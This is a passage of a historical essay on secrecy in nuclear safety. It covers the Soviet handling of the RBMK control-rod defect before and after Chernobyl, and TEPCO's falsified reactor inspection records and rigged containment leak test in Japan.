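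On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that a scram might add reactivity if a reactor had just dropped to half power, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It asked the designers to remove the water beneath the displacers and to study possible accidents using the rods' measured behaviour. Until that was done, it wanted a limit on the number of rods that staff could withdraw completely.

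The chief designer, the institute NIKIET, then informed the plants in a letter of 2 February 1984. Forgotten Chernobyl, a history website, has published a translation. The website attributes the letter to Ignalina's operators, but the sender's code and INSAG-7's references both point to NIKIET. The mailing list included the heads of the Chernobyl, Kursk, Smolensk and Ignalina plants, and named Chernobyl's director, Viktor Brukhanov.

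Yuri Cherkashov, NIKIET's deputy head, explained in the letter how the columns of water caused the effect. He proposed that no more than 150 of an RBMK-1000's rods (the Chernobyl type had 211) should be fully withdrawn at once, and that the others should be inserted at least half a metre into the core. He also suggested a longer joint between absorber and displacer, rods without displacers, and a core one metre shorter.

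Cherkashov was much less concerned than the Kurchatov Institute. He called the effect "a known phenomenon" and wrote that decisions on it had already been made. The largest increase in reactivity in the tests was 0.03β, when 24 emergency rods moved together. When all the rods dropped at once, including those already partway in, reactivity did not increase. But the tests were done on reactors that were just starting up. Dyatlov cites calculations of an increase of about one β, some thirty times the largest in the tests, for the night of the accident, when the core was old and almost all the rods were out.

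NIKIET did not change the rods as proposed, and the limit of 150 never entered the operating rules. The IAEA's advisers concluded that the matter had apparently been forgotten. The limit would not have been enough anyway. Shteynberg's commission calculated that staff could have obeyed it and still run the reactor with a margin of only three to five rods. Earlier, in February 1977, the chief designer had suggested that a scram should also push the short rods at the bottom of the core upwards, which would have countered the surge there. When unit 4 exploded nine years later, it and most other RBMKs still lacked this change.

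The information also did not spread within the plants. Chernobyl NPP accuses the designers of concealing the reactor's defects from the staff, but acknowledges that the managers of every RBMK plant knew about the 1983 findings. Brukhanov may not have read the letter closely, and its tone gave him little reason to worry. Even so, NIKIET had told the plant's management, but nobody told the operators who would press the scram button.

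### Secrecy or neglect?

The people who could have redesigned the rods had known about the defect for more than two years and needed no further information to fix it. Less than six weeks after the explosion, they announced the main remedies, including extra absorbers, a higher margin and a new stop that kept the rods from rising all the way out of the core.

Shteynberg's commission was inconsistent about why the designers had waited. It wrote in one passage that they had realised the full danger of a low margin and failed to tell the staff, but elsewhere that they had never calculated the possible consequences and did not understand that the defects could lead to disaster. Dyatlov, who had every reason to accuse them, thought they had no clear idea of the danger, because their inaction would otherwise be very strange. His reading fits the evidence better. Many in the industry believed that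 the conditions for a dangerous positive scram would never occur, and Cherkashov's letter suggests that he shared that belief. The designers seem to have neglected a defect they underestimated, rather than hidden one they knew could destroy a reactor.

Nobody was responsible for making them act, either. NIKIET designed the reactor, the Kurchatov Institute directed the science, another institute designed the rest of the plant, and the Ministry of Energy ran it. Each answered only for its own part. The plants needed the designers' approval to make important changes, but the designers were not responsible for the plants' safety. The Soviet Union had no operator with full responsibility and matching power, which could have refused to run the reactor until NIKIET replaced the rods.

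A strong regulator might have forced the designers to address the defects. Soviet rules required designers to list every way a plant broke the safety regulations and to obtain permission for each. The designers of Chernobyl's unit 4 listed no violations, although the reactor broke many of the regulations, and the regulator approved the design in 1975. Until 1984 the regulator was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which had developed the reactor and was therefore supervising itself.

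The demand for electricity made matters worse. The designers had decided that in most emergencies the reactor should reduce power in a controlled way instead of shutting down completely, because suddenly losing a large plant would disrupt the grid. Bonuses and penalties also encouraged staff to put production ahead of safety.

The clearest harm from secrecy was that Chernobyl's staff knew practically nothing about the 1975 accident at Leningrad, which closely resembled the hours before the Chernobyl explosion. In both cases the power fell unexpectedly, xenon built up, and the staff withdrew almost every control rod to keep the reactor running. If Chernobyl's staff had known that an RBMK had wrecked part of its core in this condition, they would have had a strong reason to stop. They would have known that a low reactivity margin was dangerous, though they would not have learned from Leningrad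 that a scram could raise the power. They might still have continued, because they were under pressure to finish a test.

Secrecy also helped prolong the neglect by keeping the design from independent experts. The IAEA's advisers believed that a competent outside review would surely have found the defects, and events after the accident support them. Soviet scientists released data on the reactor at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986. Analysts elsewhere then found that the void effect alone could not easily explain the power surge, and they looked for another cause. Some in the West publicly proposed the positive scram, apparently before any Soviet expert had acknowledged it.

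## What Soviet authorities hid after the Chernobyl explosion

The Soviet delegation left the control rod defect out of its account of the accident in Vienna in August 1986, so Western analysts had to work it out for themselves. By then Soviet authorities had been withholding information about Chernobyl for four months.

### The first days

An explosion destroyed the core of Unit 4 at 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April. Viktor Brukhanov, the plant's director, reported to Moscow that the fire was out and the reactor undamaged. The Ministry of Energy then told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that staff were cooling the core and that health officials saw no need to evacuate anyone. Both messages appear in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a document collection from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

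Some of the understatement of radiation levels was honest error. The plant's ordinary meters could read no higher than about 3.6 roentgens an hour (the roentgen is an old unit of radiation exposure), and levels near the reactor were hundreds of times higher. But by several accounts the plant's civil defence chief warned the director, Brukhanov, that a meter with a higher range had also gone off its scale, and Brukhanov did not believe him. *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4*, Higginbotham's guide to the archives behind his history of the disaster, says that later that morning Brukhanov signed an accident report that greatly understated the radiation. He may have sincerely trusted the ordinary meters, or he may have wanted to believe their lower readings.

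The silence in Pripyat, the plant's town of about 45,000 people, is harder to excuse. Vladimir Gubarev, science editor of the party newspaper *Pravda*, later wrote to the party leadership that the radiation situation there had been clear within an hour. At 8 p.m. on Saturday the Ukrainian government secretly ordered 1,125 buses for an evacuation, which began on Sunday afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion. The officials who ordered the buses knew enough on Saturday evening to tell residents to stay indoors, but they did not.

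On Monday 28 April, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a nuclear plant north of Stockholm. Swedish scientists soon traced the fallout to the Soviet Union. According to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), the second volume of the same collection, the CIA learned of the accident from Sweden that day.

When the Politburo met the same day, its members heard that 130 people had radiation poisoning and that radiation near the reactor was 1,000 roentgens, according to the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986). Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov added that the radioactive cloud had reached Vilnius, several hundred kilometres away, the day before. The leaders could no longer claim ignorance. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted to publish a statement quickly, and several colleagues agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin,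 a former ambassador to Washington, pointed out that the Americans would notice the cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the head of state, asked for wording that would not cause panic.

The Politburo record shows that Soviet leaders expected foreigners to find out about the accident, but it doesn't mention Sweden, which often gets the credit for forcing the Soviet announcement. That evening the state news agency, TASS, announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl, that victims were receiving help and that a government commission was at work. TASS gave no radiation levels or advice. A protocol in the National Security Archive shows that the Politburo's emergency group later approved separate texts for the press, for capitalist leaders and for socialist leaders. Anger abroad at the delay led governments to agree a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents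 that September.

Soviet authorities kept quiet partly because they feared panic, but their silence did little to prevent it. Higginbotham reports that by 30 April police informants in Ukraine were hearing talk of up to 600 deaths, although the explosion had killed two people. A Swedish government report that Savranskaya reproduces found that even complete openness did not always satisfy the public, partly because the figures kept changing and the units were confusing.

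On 30 April contaminated river water reached Kyiv, about 130 km south of the plant, and Ukraine's health ministry counted 468 people in hospital, 79 of them children. Children marched in Kyiv's May Day parade the next morning. Serhii Plokhy's *Chernobyl* (2018) reports that Volodymyr Shcherbytsky, the Ukrainian party leader, told colleagues that Gorbachev had threatened to expel him from the party if he bungled the parade. This is a second-hand account of Shcherbytsky's claim, and he had reason to shift the blame.

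The clearest harm from the delay came from milk. British officials had banned local milk within days of the Windscale fire, but many children near Chernobyl kept drinking milk that contained radioactive iodine. By 2005 the United Nations' radiation committee had counted more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people exposed as children or teenagers, and it attributed a large share of them to the contaminated milk.

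### Radiation and health records

Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist who won a seat in the Soviet parliament, copied the emergency group's secret protocols in 1991. They show that on 12 May 1986, 10,198 people were in hospital for examination or treatment and 345 had symptoms of radiation sickness. On 8 May, the Health Ministry had raised the population's permitted radiation exposure tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases. Hospitals then discharged patients en masse, and Yaroshinskaya concludes in her essay for the National Security Archive that the new limits had "healed" them.

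Her inference is only partly convincing. Doctors diagnose acute radiation sickness from symptoms and blood counts, and a new limit does not change those. Most of the 10,198 were also under examination. Specialists later confirmed 134 cases, fewer than the secret count. But the limits affected where people could live and what they could eat, and the government kept the change secret. In August the same group recommended spreading contaminated meat around the country and mixing it into sausages, one part to ten parts of normal meat. Dilution lowered each person's dose, but shoppers could not avoid the contaminated meat.

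On 21 May, Shchepin (1986), a deputy health minister, sent a telegram from Moscow instructing Ukrainian hospitals to record "vegetative-vascular dystonia", a Soviet diagnosis for a nervous complaint, for patients under observation after exposure who showed no signs of serious radiation sickness. Higginbotham calls this a cover-up of the extent of exposure. Doctors still had to name and grade serious radiation sickness, so the order was narrower than some retellings suggest. Hospitals seem to have gone further than the order. A KGB document quoted by Euromaidan Press (2021) shows that the Kyiv regional hospital and 25 others cited ministry instructions when giving the dystonia diagnosis to patients with signs of radiation sickness. The regional hospital's chief physician warned that this could later confuse treatment and decisions about disability pensions. The misdiagnoses also left researchers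 with records that listed exposed people as having a nervous complaint.

In July 1986 officials circulated a list of 26 classified topics. The first, information revealing the accident's true causes, is marked "Secret" in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *List of Information Subject to Classification concerning Questions Associated with the Accident* (1986). A government decree of September 1987 closed off almost all data on the environmental damage, including where radiation exceeded the permitted maximum. The KGB also managed what foreign reporters heard. When Steven Strasser of *Newsweek* visited Kyiv in June 1986, he spoke only to KGB agents and sources under their control, according to Euromaidan Press' *Chornobyl nuclear disaster was tragedy in the making, declassified KGB files show*.

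Health Minister Yevgeny Chazov told the party leadership in late 1987 that doctors had 620,016 people under observation and had admitted 5,213 to hospital with illnesses he described as unrelated to radiation. He may have been right about most of them, since a screening programme of that size finds a lot of ordinary disease, but nobody outside could check without the data.

Historians agree that the state hid health data but disagree about how much illness the data would have revealed. Kate Brown argues in *Manual for Survival* (2019), largely from Soviet health archives, that low doses harmed far more people than international agencies accept. Jim Smith, a British environmental scientist, has objected that she left out much of the published research on radiation. A 2005 United Nations study projected about 4,000 deaths among the most exposed groups, while Greenpeace estimated 200,000 deaths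 for 1990 to 2004 alone. The dispute is hard to settle partly because secrecy left gaps in the records of diagnoses and early doses that nobody can now fill.

### What the Politburo heard in July

Boris Shcherbina, the deputy prime minister who led the government investigation, presented its findings to the Politburo on 3 July 1986. He first cited the staff's mistakes, then said design flaws had turned them into a catastrophe. Steam raised the reactor's power about twice as strongly as the designers had projected, and the control rods could strengthen that effect as they began to enter the core. "RBMK reactors are potentially dangerous", he said, according to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986). His experts predicted that an international inspection would lead to the reactor being "ostracized".

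The discussion was unusually frank. Valery Legasov, first deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, admitted that specialists had known about the RBMK's weak spot for 15 years. Alexander Meshkov of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which had developed the reactor, insisted that the reactor was safe if staff followed the rules. Gorbachev accused him of trying to conceal obvious facts.

The public heard much less. *Pravda* did not report the session until 20 July, according to *Июль 1986 года*, the Gorbachev Foundation's chronicle of that month. TASS blamed the accident on "gross breaches" of the operating regulations by the plant's workers, according to NZPA-Reuter's *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident*. TASS also announced the dismissal of Meshkov and of a deputy director of the institute that had designed the reactor. A careful reader could have guessed that the design was partly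 at fault, but TASS did not explain how.

### The Vienna meeting

Legasov led the Soviet delegation to the IAEA's review meeting in Vienna on 25–29 August, where about 600 experts were due to discuss a 382-page Soviet report. The report stressed the staff's negligence but conceded that steam made the reactor hard to control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*. It listed longer control rods among the planned improvements, but the delegation did not disclose that the existing rods could raise the power during an emergency shutdown.

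The Soviet account to the IAEA was selective and misleading about the accident's causes. Legasov had attended the Politburo session seven weeks earlier. Nikolai Shteynberg's commission later established that reports to the government's investigators had identified some of the design defects by early June, and that the papers for the IAEA omitted these defects. However, the delegates were not free to disclose the accident's true causes, because the July list had made them a state secret.

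The IAEA's advisory group wrote the *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1, in the week after the meeting, with Soviet experts available to help. The report praised the "frank and open presentation" and described how staff had deliberately broken rules by withdrawing most of the control rods, but it warned that it would be surprising if every detail proved correct.

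The advisers could do little to test what they heard. They could not compare the alleged violations with the plant's rules, and the Soviet reconstruction rested on a computer model fitted to sparse and inaccurate measurements. They relied on what Soviet experts told them in conversation for one serious charge, that the rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat. A larger panel would have done no better, because its members would have worked from the same material. The advisers also made a mistake of their own, which they acknowledged in 1992. They found the Soviet explanation plausible and did not try to develop alternatives, though they recognised that others were possible.

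Along with its explanation, the delegation handed over measurements, including the positions of the rods and the distribution of power in the core just before the accident. Analysts elsewhere used these figures to infer the positive scram, which the delegation had left out.

### Why leave out the rods?

Fifteen RBMKs had entered service, and the type supplied about half of the Soviet Union's nuclear electricity. If the staff of one plant had caused the accident, the remedy was training and discipline, but a shutdown system that could raise the power cast doubt on every RBMK, including Chernobyl's units 1 and 2, which the government planned to restart in October. Soviet leaders were also thinking about exports, and in April Gromyko had suggested giving friendly countries special information because they bought Soviet equipment for their nuclear plants. The people best able to explain the control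 rods worked at the institutes that had designed and approved them.

The government did not hide the problem from the engineers who had to fix it, and by July they had begun the repairs, which reduced output. But foreign experts and people living near the other RBMKs could not judge whether the repairs went far enough. Viktor Sidorenko, a senior official at the nuclear regulator, had written that even rebuilt RBMKs would fall short of modern international standards. Gorbachev mentioned this at the closed July session.

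### The trial and the correction

In July 1987 a court sitting in the town of Chernobyl convicted six plant officials. Brukhanov, chief engineer Nikolai Fomin and deputy chief engineer Anatoly Dyatlov each received ten years. None of the reactor's designers stood trial, although some had lost their posts.

About two months later, at another IAEA conference in Vienna, Soviet experts acknowledged for the first time that a scram could raise the reactor's power, but the main Soviet paper on the accident kept to the official version. In a report it approved after the 1986 meeting, either before this conference or soon afterwards, the Kurchatov Institute called the effect of the rods' graphite displacers the only explanation that did not contradict the data.

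The Soviet regulator set up Shteynberg's commission in February 1990. Shteynberg had been Chernobyl's chief engineer after the accident, so he was not neutral between the plants and the designers. But his commission supported its case with design documents and safety rules, and it also faulted the staff, concluding that their errors began the accident and the reactor's defects made it a disaster.

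The IAEA's advisers revised their findings in 1992, in INSAG-7. They withdrew or weakened most of the specific charges against the staff.

| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Staff ran the reactor below 700 megawatts, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
| They switched off the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer could authorise this and did. It did not affect the accident, but leaving the system off for about 11 hours at half power showed a poor attitude to safety |
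| They blocked the automatic shutdown that would have followed the loss of both turbines | Procedures required this at low power, and that shutdown might itself have destroyed the reactor |
| They disabled the protection against low water in the steam drums | Protection at a lower water level still worked |
| They ran all eight main pumps | No document forbade this, but the flow through some pumps was too high |
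| They kept too few rods in the core | The charge stands, and the breach was more dangerous than the advisers had realised in 1986 |

The advisers also still criticized the staff for changing the test on the spot and going ahead at 200 megawatts when they could not reach the planned 700. That criticism did not depend on any disputed rule. The advisers called it "reprehensible" that the rod defect had gone uncorrected for so long, and wrote that INSAG-1 would have been different if the Soviet side had revealed the defect. They did not retract INSAG-1 as a whole.

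### Dyatlov's objections

Dyatlov spent almost four years in prison before his release on health grounds in October 1990. He thought the revision was far too timid. In his 1995 article for Nuclear Engineering International, he objected above all to the advisers' view that the scram "may well have been" the decisive factor. He believed it caused the explosion outright. He recalled that staff pressed the button calmly because the test was over, and argued that they could not be expected to compensate for design errors nobody had told them about.

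Dyatlov also disputed the charge about the test. He said he had chosen 700 megawatts himself, for reasons unrelated to the reactor's stability, and that the regulations allowed 200. By his account, he stayed at 200 because it was enough for the test, not because staff could not raise the power further. This answers the claim that he broke a rule, but does little to answer the complaint that he altered a test while the reactor was in an unfamiliar state.

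Dyatlov accepted that the operators had, as he put it, seven rods on their conscience, because the reactivity margin had fallen to eight rods when the minimum was 15. Using another scientist's figures, he calculated that the shortfall added only 0.14 percent to a void effect of 2.5 to 3 percent. His calculation is reasonable but omits the other danger of a low margin, that an emergency shutdown could at first add reactivity. The staff's breach therefore mattered more than Dyatlov allowed, though they had no way of knowing why.

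Dyatlov wrote that the Soviet officials who advised the IAEA on the revision included Yuri Cherkashov, whose 1984 letter had treated the rod effect as a minor matter, and Armen Abagyan, who had helped to present the Soviet case in 1986. He thought INSAG-7 still leaned towards blaming the staff because these men were involved and because the IAEA's own advisers were loyal to their first report. He did thank those advisers for reprinting the Shteynberg report and a second Soviet study, led by Abagyan. He considered the facts in both accurate, and specialists could now draw their own conclusions from them.

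## TEPCO's falsified inspection records, 1986–2002

Maintenance engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), Japan's largest electric utility, hid cracks in their reactors from the regulator for more than a decade. Unlike the Soviet state, which hid the RBMK's defects by official order, they worked for a private company and had no weapons programme to protect or accident to explain. The affair became public in August 2002, and within eight months all of TEPCO's reactors were shut down.

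TEPCO ran 17 boiling water reactors at three plants: six at Fukushima Daiichi, four at Fukushima Daini and seven at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. Japanese law required an inspection of each reactor about once a year. According to the Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Third Review Meeting* (2004), government inspectors checked only the equipment most important to safety and left the rest to the operator. TEPCO hired contractors, chiefly the Japanese unit of General Electric (GE), for much of this "self-imposed" inspection. GE, an American company, had designed the reactor type.

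The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Until January 2001 that was the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI). Regulation then passed to a new Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) inside MITI's successor, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

### How staff hid the cracks

In September 2002 TEPCO published its findings on 29 suspect cases. TEPCO's *Cases where inappropriate actions were identified* lists 16 in which it judged that its staff had acted improperly. Most of the 13 cases it cleared involved worn pump parts or cracked bolts that staff had replaced and reported. NISA's preliminary results were similar, with possible breaches of technical requirements in six cases, neglect or falsification in five, a poor attitude to safety in four and no problem in 14, according to The Japan Times. Both counts started from GE's records,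 so they missed whatever other contractors had found.

Nine of the 16 improper cases concerned a core shroud, the steel cylinder around the core of a boiling water reactor that directs the flow of cooling water. In all nine, the Japanese version of the inspection report left out some or all of the cracks or signs of cracks. TEPCO acknowledged that the English version had included them in six of these cases. An official who read only the Japanese version would have thought most of these shrouds were sound.

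The differences between the English and Japanese reports became a problem in 1998, when MITI received an anonymous tip about cracks at Fukushima Daiichi unit 2 and sent inspectors. TEPCO had reported one set of cracks in the unit's shroud four years earlier but had not reported others, some of which also ran almost all the way round. Before the inspectors checked the records, TEPCO asked for the unreported cracks to be removed from the English report so that it would match the Japanese one. The old shroud was by then on a temporary stand, awaiting removal, and staff placed a metal plate at the base of the stand to hide the cracks from the inspectors.

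In five cases TEPCO staff gave MITI or its successor a false date of discovery, which made a late report look prompt. In September 1996, for example, they found cracks in a jet pump pipe at Daiichi unit 1, but reported that they had found them in November. At unit 4 they found a crack in the housing of a neutron monitor in 1992 and reported it only in 1997. They asked the plant's manufacturer to revise its data to match their report, and later altered the data again to hide the first revision. Hitachi has described what seems to be the same case. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, a senior official in Hitachi's nuclear design division agreed to delete the finding because TEPCO was a client.

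In 1993, TEPCO staff found a crack at Daiichi unit 1 in the core spray sparger, a perforated pipe that sprays water onto the fuel in an emergency. They held the pipe together with four clamps and painted the clamps black so that nobody would notice them. TEPCO told MITI about the crack in 1999 but gave a false date for its discovery.

GE's staff mostly went along with this. They revised an inspection report on a steam dryer when TEPCO ordered them to, and TEPCO asked them for data sheets that dated welds from 1993 to 1995. In June 1997 GE did propose that its report on Fukushima Daini unit 3 mention signs of cracks in the shroud, but TEPCO declined.

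Several shrouds were so badly cracked that TEPCO replaced them, but it misled the public about the reason. It said the replacements at Daiichi units 1, 3 and 5 were a "preventive measure" and that it had found no cracks there, according to Nuke Info Tokyo's *Revelation of Endless N-damage Cover-ups* (2002). *Nuke Info Tokyo* is the newsletter of the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group, but TEPCO's own tables confirm that all three shrouds had cracks.

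### What a cracked shroud endangers

A shroud consists of stainless steel rings welded together inside the reactor vessel. Water flows down the gap between the shroud and the vessel wall, turns at the bottom and rises through the fuel. The shroud also supports the plates that keep the fuel assemblies aligned so that the control rods can move between them. The shroud is entirely inside the vessel, so a crack in it can't let radioactive water out of the reactor. A short or shallow crack also barely weakens it.

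A deep crack that runs most of the way round is more serious. According to a 1996 report by the American NRC, summarised by Nuke Info Tokyo, a crack right through the wall disturbs the flow of water in normal operation. The greater danger is that a main steam pipe or a recirculation pipe might break while the shroud is cracked this way. The forces could pull the shroud apart, and the displaced pieces could interfere with the emergency spray and the control rods. Such a break is very unlikely, but a reactor's emergency systems are meant to handle it. A badly cracked shroud therefore reduces a safety margin without causing any trouble from day to day.

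Operators in the United States, Sweden, Taiwan, Spain and Germany were finding cracks like those in TEPCO's reactors in the same years. The cause was stress corrosion cracking, in which hot water slowly attacks steel that is under tension, usually near a weld.

### The rigged leak test

A month after the first revelations, a newspaper reported that TEPCO had cheated in a test of the containment at Fukushima Daiichi unit 1. The containment is the sealed structure around the reactor vessel, meant to hold in radioactive material if the fuel melts. Staff test it by raising the pressure inside, closing the valves and measuring how much gas escapes.

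TEPCO hired five outside lawyers to investigate. TEPCO's *Interim Findings of the Investigation Team* records that they confirmed staff had fed air into the containment during the 1991 and 1992 inspections through two of the plant's compressed air systems, which made up for the air leaking out. In 1992 staff also used a board to block a pipe beyond a leaking valve. Government inspectors attended both tests. Nuclear Engineering International cites reports that the true leak rate was 2 percent a day, above the limit of 0.45 percent, and that staff got the reading down to 0.12 percent.

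The lawyers found no dishonesty in more than 200 other leak tests at TEPCO's plants. This finding is weaker than those on unit 1, because for most of the other tests the lawyers reviewed surveys by TEPCO and the manufacturer. TEPCO dismissed one employee and punished eight others, and Hitachi, which had done some of the inspection work, cut its president's pay, according to Modern Power Systems. NISA suspended operation of unit 1 for a year.

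Unlike in the shroud cases, the law required the leak test, so nobody could claim to be unsure whether to report the result. The test also had a clear numerical limit, and the staff knew the containment's leak rate exceeded it.

### Sugaoka's letter

Kei Sugaoka, a Japanese-American inspector who had worked for GE at Fukushima Daiichi, exposed TEPCO, according to a *New York Times* article excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Culture of Complicity Tied to Fukushima* (2011). His letter reached MITI on 3 July 2000. He wrote that he had been made to sign a report on a 1989 inspection that omitted six cracks in unit 1's steam dryer, which were bad enough to require a replacement, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *東京電力（株）の点検作業不正記載について* (2002). A steam dryer removes water droplets from steam before it reaches the turbine.

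Japan had created a formal system for such allegations only the month before, and Sugaoka's was the first. MITI mishandled it by telephoning TEPCO the next day and asking it to check the report, so the company learned what the ministry was looking for before anyone had secured the records. TEPCO answered that it could not confirm the problem. Inspectors who visited the reactor in September found nothing. By some accounts, TEPCO had already repaired the dryer and destroyed the inspection records, which it kept for only a year.

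On 25 December 2000 MITI sent TEPCO documents bearing Sugaoka's signature and notes of his conversations with officials, which included his name. The Japan Times revealed this in 2002 and quoted sources who called it a violation of government policy on protecting informants. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's chronology, Sugaoka had asked in August 2000 to remain anonymous, but when he sent a second allegation in November, about a wrench left in a reactor, he told officials that they could disclose his identity to those concerned. MITI may therefore have thought it had permission. If so, NISA gave reporters a poor excuse when it said the case had taken two years because it needed time to protect the informant. GE had already laid Sugaoka off for another reason, according to Nuke Info Tokyo, so he had less to fear than an inspector who still worked there.

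TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events* shows that the inquiry moved slowly. MITI put its questions in writing in December 2000, and TEPCO did not formally reply about the steam dryer until August 2001. In between, NISA suggested that TEPCO ask GE for information, and GE replied that the manager responsible had left the company. In October 2001, fifteen months after Sugaoka's letter, TEPCO was still concealing cracks from the officials investigating it. Its report to METI that month on planned shroud inspections left out earlier signs of cracks at three reactors.

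NISA apparently did not approach GE until November 2001, according to a source quoted by Modern Power Systems. GE had kept its own copies of the inspection documents, which led to disclosures that the ministry's letters to TEPCO had failed to obtain. In May 2002 GE told TEPCO that there might be 24 more cases. The number soon rose to 26, and in August TEPCO described them to NISA.

Nuclear Engineering International reported at the time that METI had colluded in hiding the problems. The known facts fit deference better than collusion, since officials kept asking questions but relied on the accused company to answer them. The government itself blamed the age of the events and the missing records. The Christian Science Monitor's *Cracks in Japan's energy sector* quoted the industry minister, Takeo Hiranuma, as admitting that "two years is too long". *Nuke Info Tokyo*, citing unnamed sources,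 made the graver allegation that MITI itself had told utilities to hide accident reports. It also complained that NISA had never investigated the ministry.

### From the announcement to the shutdown

NISA announced the 29 cases on 29 August 2002. The Japan Times' *Koizumi, Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (2002) reported that NISA believed up to eight reactors might still be running with cracked parts but let them continue because it saw no serious effect on safety. Modern Power Systems noted that TEPCO tried to suggest that it and GE had discovered the discrepancies themselves and reported them voluntarily. On 2 September, TEPCO announced that its chairman Hiroshi Araki, its president Nobuya Minami, the executive vice president in charge of nuclear power and two senior counsellors would resign.

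The fraud in the leak test did more than the cracks to close the reactors. NISA wanted new leak tests on all of TEPCO's containments, in addition to the extra checks for cracks. On 15 April 2003 TEPCO shut down the last of its 17 reactors, which together could supply 17,308 megawatts, according to Nuke Info Tokyo's *All 17 of TEPCO's units shut down*. The company faced a possible power shortage that summer. Japan's reactors had produced more than 80 percent of their maximum output in the years up to 2001, but produced only 59.7 percent in fiscal year 2003. Daiichi unit 1, where the steam dryer had cracked and the containment had leaked, was the last to restart, in 2005.

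The governors of Fukushima and Niigata, the prefectures where the plants stood, withdrew their consent for TEPCO to burn fuel containing plutonium, which was a central part of national energy policy. Utilities froze plans for six new reactors, including two that belonged to a separate operator, the Japan Atomic Power Company.

### What other utilities admitted

On 30 August NISA ordered the other operators to search their own records. Within four weeks several had admitted that they too had kept cracks from the regulator. Chubu Electric confirmed that it had given incomplete reports on units 1 and 3 of its Hamaoka plant. At unit 3 it had left out eight cracks in core equipment, three of which it had repaired. Tohoku Electric had not reported cracks it found in 1988 in the recirculation pipes of Onagawa unit 1. The Japan Atomic Power Company acknowledged that it had covered up shroud cracks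 at Tsuruga unit 1 after GE's inspections of 1994, 1996 and 1998.

At the same time, TEPCO admitted that it had also concealed flaws in recirculation pumps and pipes at eight reactors. Hitachi and Toshiba had done those inspections, so GE's list could not have included these flaws.

The government reported in 2004 that the other operators had left cracks unreported but had not falsified any records, which would be a lesser offence than TEPCO's at Daiichi unit 2. The evidence for this distinction is thin, because NISA relied largely on the operators' own searches, and their interim reports covered only the previous three years of self-imposed inspections, according to *Nuke Info Tokyo*. Such searches can miss a lot. In November 2002 TEPCO reported that its own search had found no new fraud that would break the technical rules or reporting duties, but in 2007 it disclosed falsified data from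 statutory inspections at 13 of its reactors.

Before August 2002, each operator had a reason to keep quiet about cracks. The operators all had a stake in the industry's reputation, and a public report from one plant would have raised questions about all the others.

### Why the engineers did it

According to TEPCO's *Motives and Background to Problems with Maintenance Work at Nuclear Power Plants*, maintenance staff and their managers cared most about finishing each inspection on time and getting the reactor running again. They feared that reporting a crack would cause a delay, because MITI could take a long time to approve a new repair method and almost all work inside the reactor had to be done under water by remote control. They also feared the public's reaction. The rules were unclear about which problems they had to report, and they came to believe they could keep quiet about any flaw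 that did not affect safety.

According to TEPCO, staff first deleted mentions of cracks and repairs from the records to avoid an argument over whether they should have reported them. They then had to change dates and hide evidence to keep the records consistent, which is how engineers who believed a crack was harmless ended up painting clamps black. The deception lasted because an honest report in 1998 would have exposed the false ones of 1994.

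TEPCO's internal audits failed to stop the falsification, and its nuclear engineers formed a small, closed group in which people could not speak their minds. Kuroda (2004), in *Lessons Learned from the TEPCO Nuclear Power Scandal*, added that the engineers were overconfident about their nuclear knowledge. He was a communications manager at TEPCO, and his account closely follows the company's. TEPCO had an interest in presenting the fraud as misguided diligence, but both accounts criticise its managers.

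Japan's technical standards made the problem worse. MITI had written them for the design and manufacture of new equipment, but it also applied them to equipment in service. Hideo Kobayashi, an engineer at Yokohama National University, explains the consequences in the Failure Knowledge Database's *Trouble hiding of Atomic Power Plant*. A factory that finds a defect in a new weld repairs or replaces the part without needing to work out how dangerous the defect is. In a reactor that had run for 20 years, the same rule required repair or replacement of any cracked part, whatever the crack's size, even though some cracking is normal in old steel and many cracks can safely be left unrepaired for a time. American engineers had had a code for assessing such cracks since the early 1970s.

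Japanese engineers thought the as-built rule was irrational, and Kobayashi believes this is partly why they ignored it. The industry could have openly pressed for a better rule. Toshiaki Enomoto, the vice president who resigned, later explained that Japan had not adopted a standard for tolerable defects because public opposition to nuclear power was so strong. In other words, operators and officials had preferred not to tell the public that reactors could run safely with cracks.

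The as-built rule explains TEPCO's silence about small cracks better than it explains the company's conduct as a whole. Other operators worked under the same rule and, if the government's account is right, did not falsify their records. The rule also had nothing to do with the leak test, whose limit nobody has called unreasonable.

### Running with assessed cracks

In October 2003 a new system replaced the as-built rule. Operators had to inspect specified equipment for cracks at least every 13 months, using ultrasound. When they found a crack, they had to measure it, estimate how fast it would grow and calculate whether the part would remain strong enough. They also had to record the result and report it to NISA. If the part passed, the reactor could run without a repair. According to Modern Power Systems, the first approvals were for cases where the operator could assure safety for five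 years.

The law also made the self-imposed inspections a legal duty. A new state body would check how operators carried them out, partly through unannounced checks of randomly chosen items. The law spelled out which events operators had to report and raised the maximum fine on a company to 100 times that on an individual. Informants could now take their allegations to the Nuclear Safety Commission, a separate government body, as well as to NISA.

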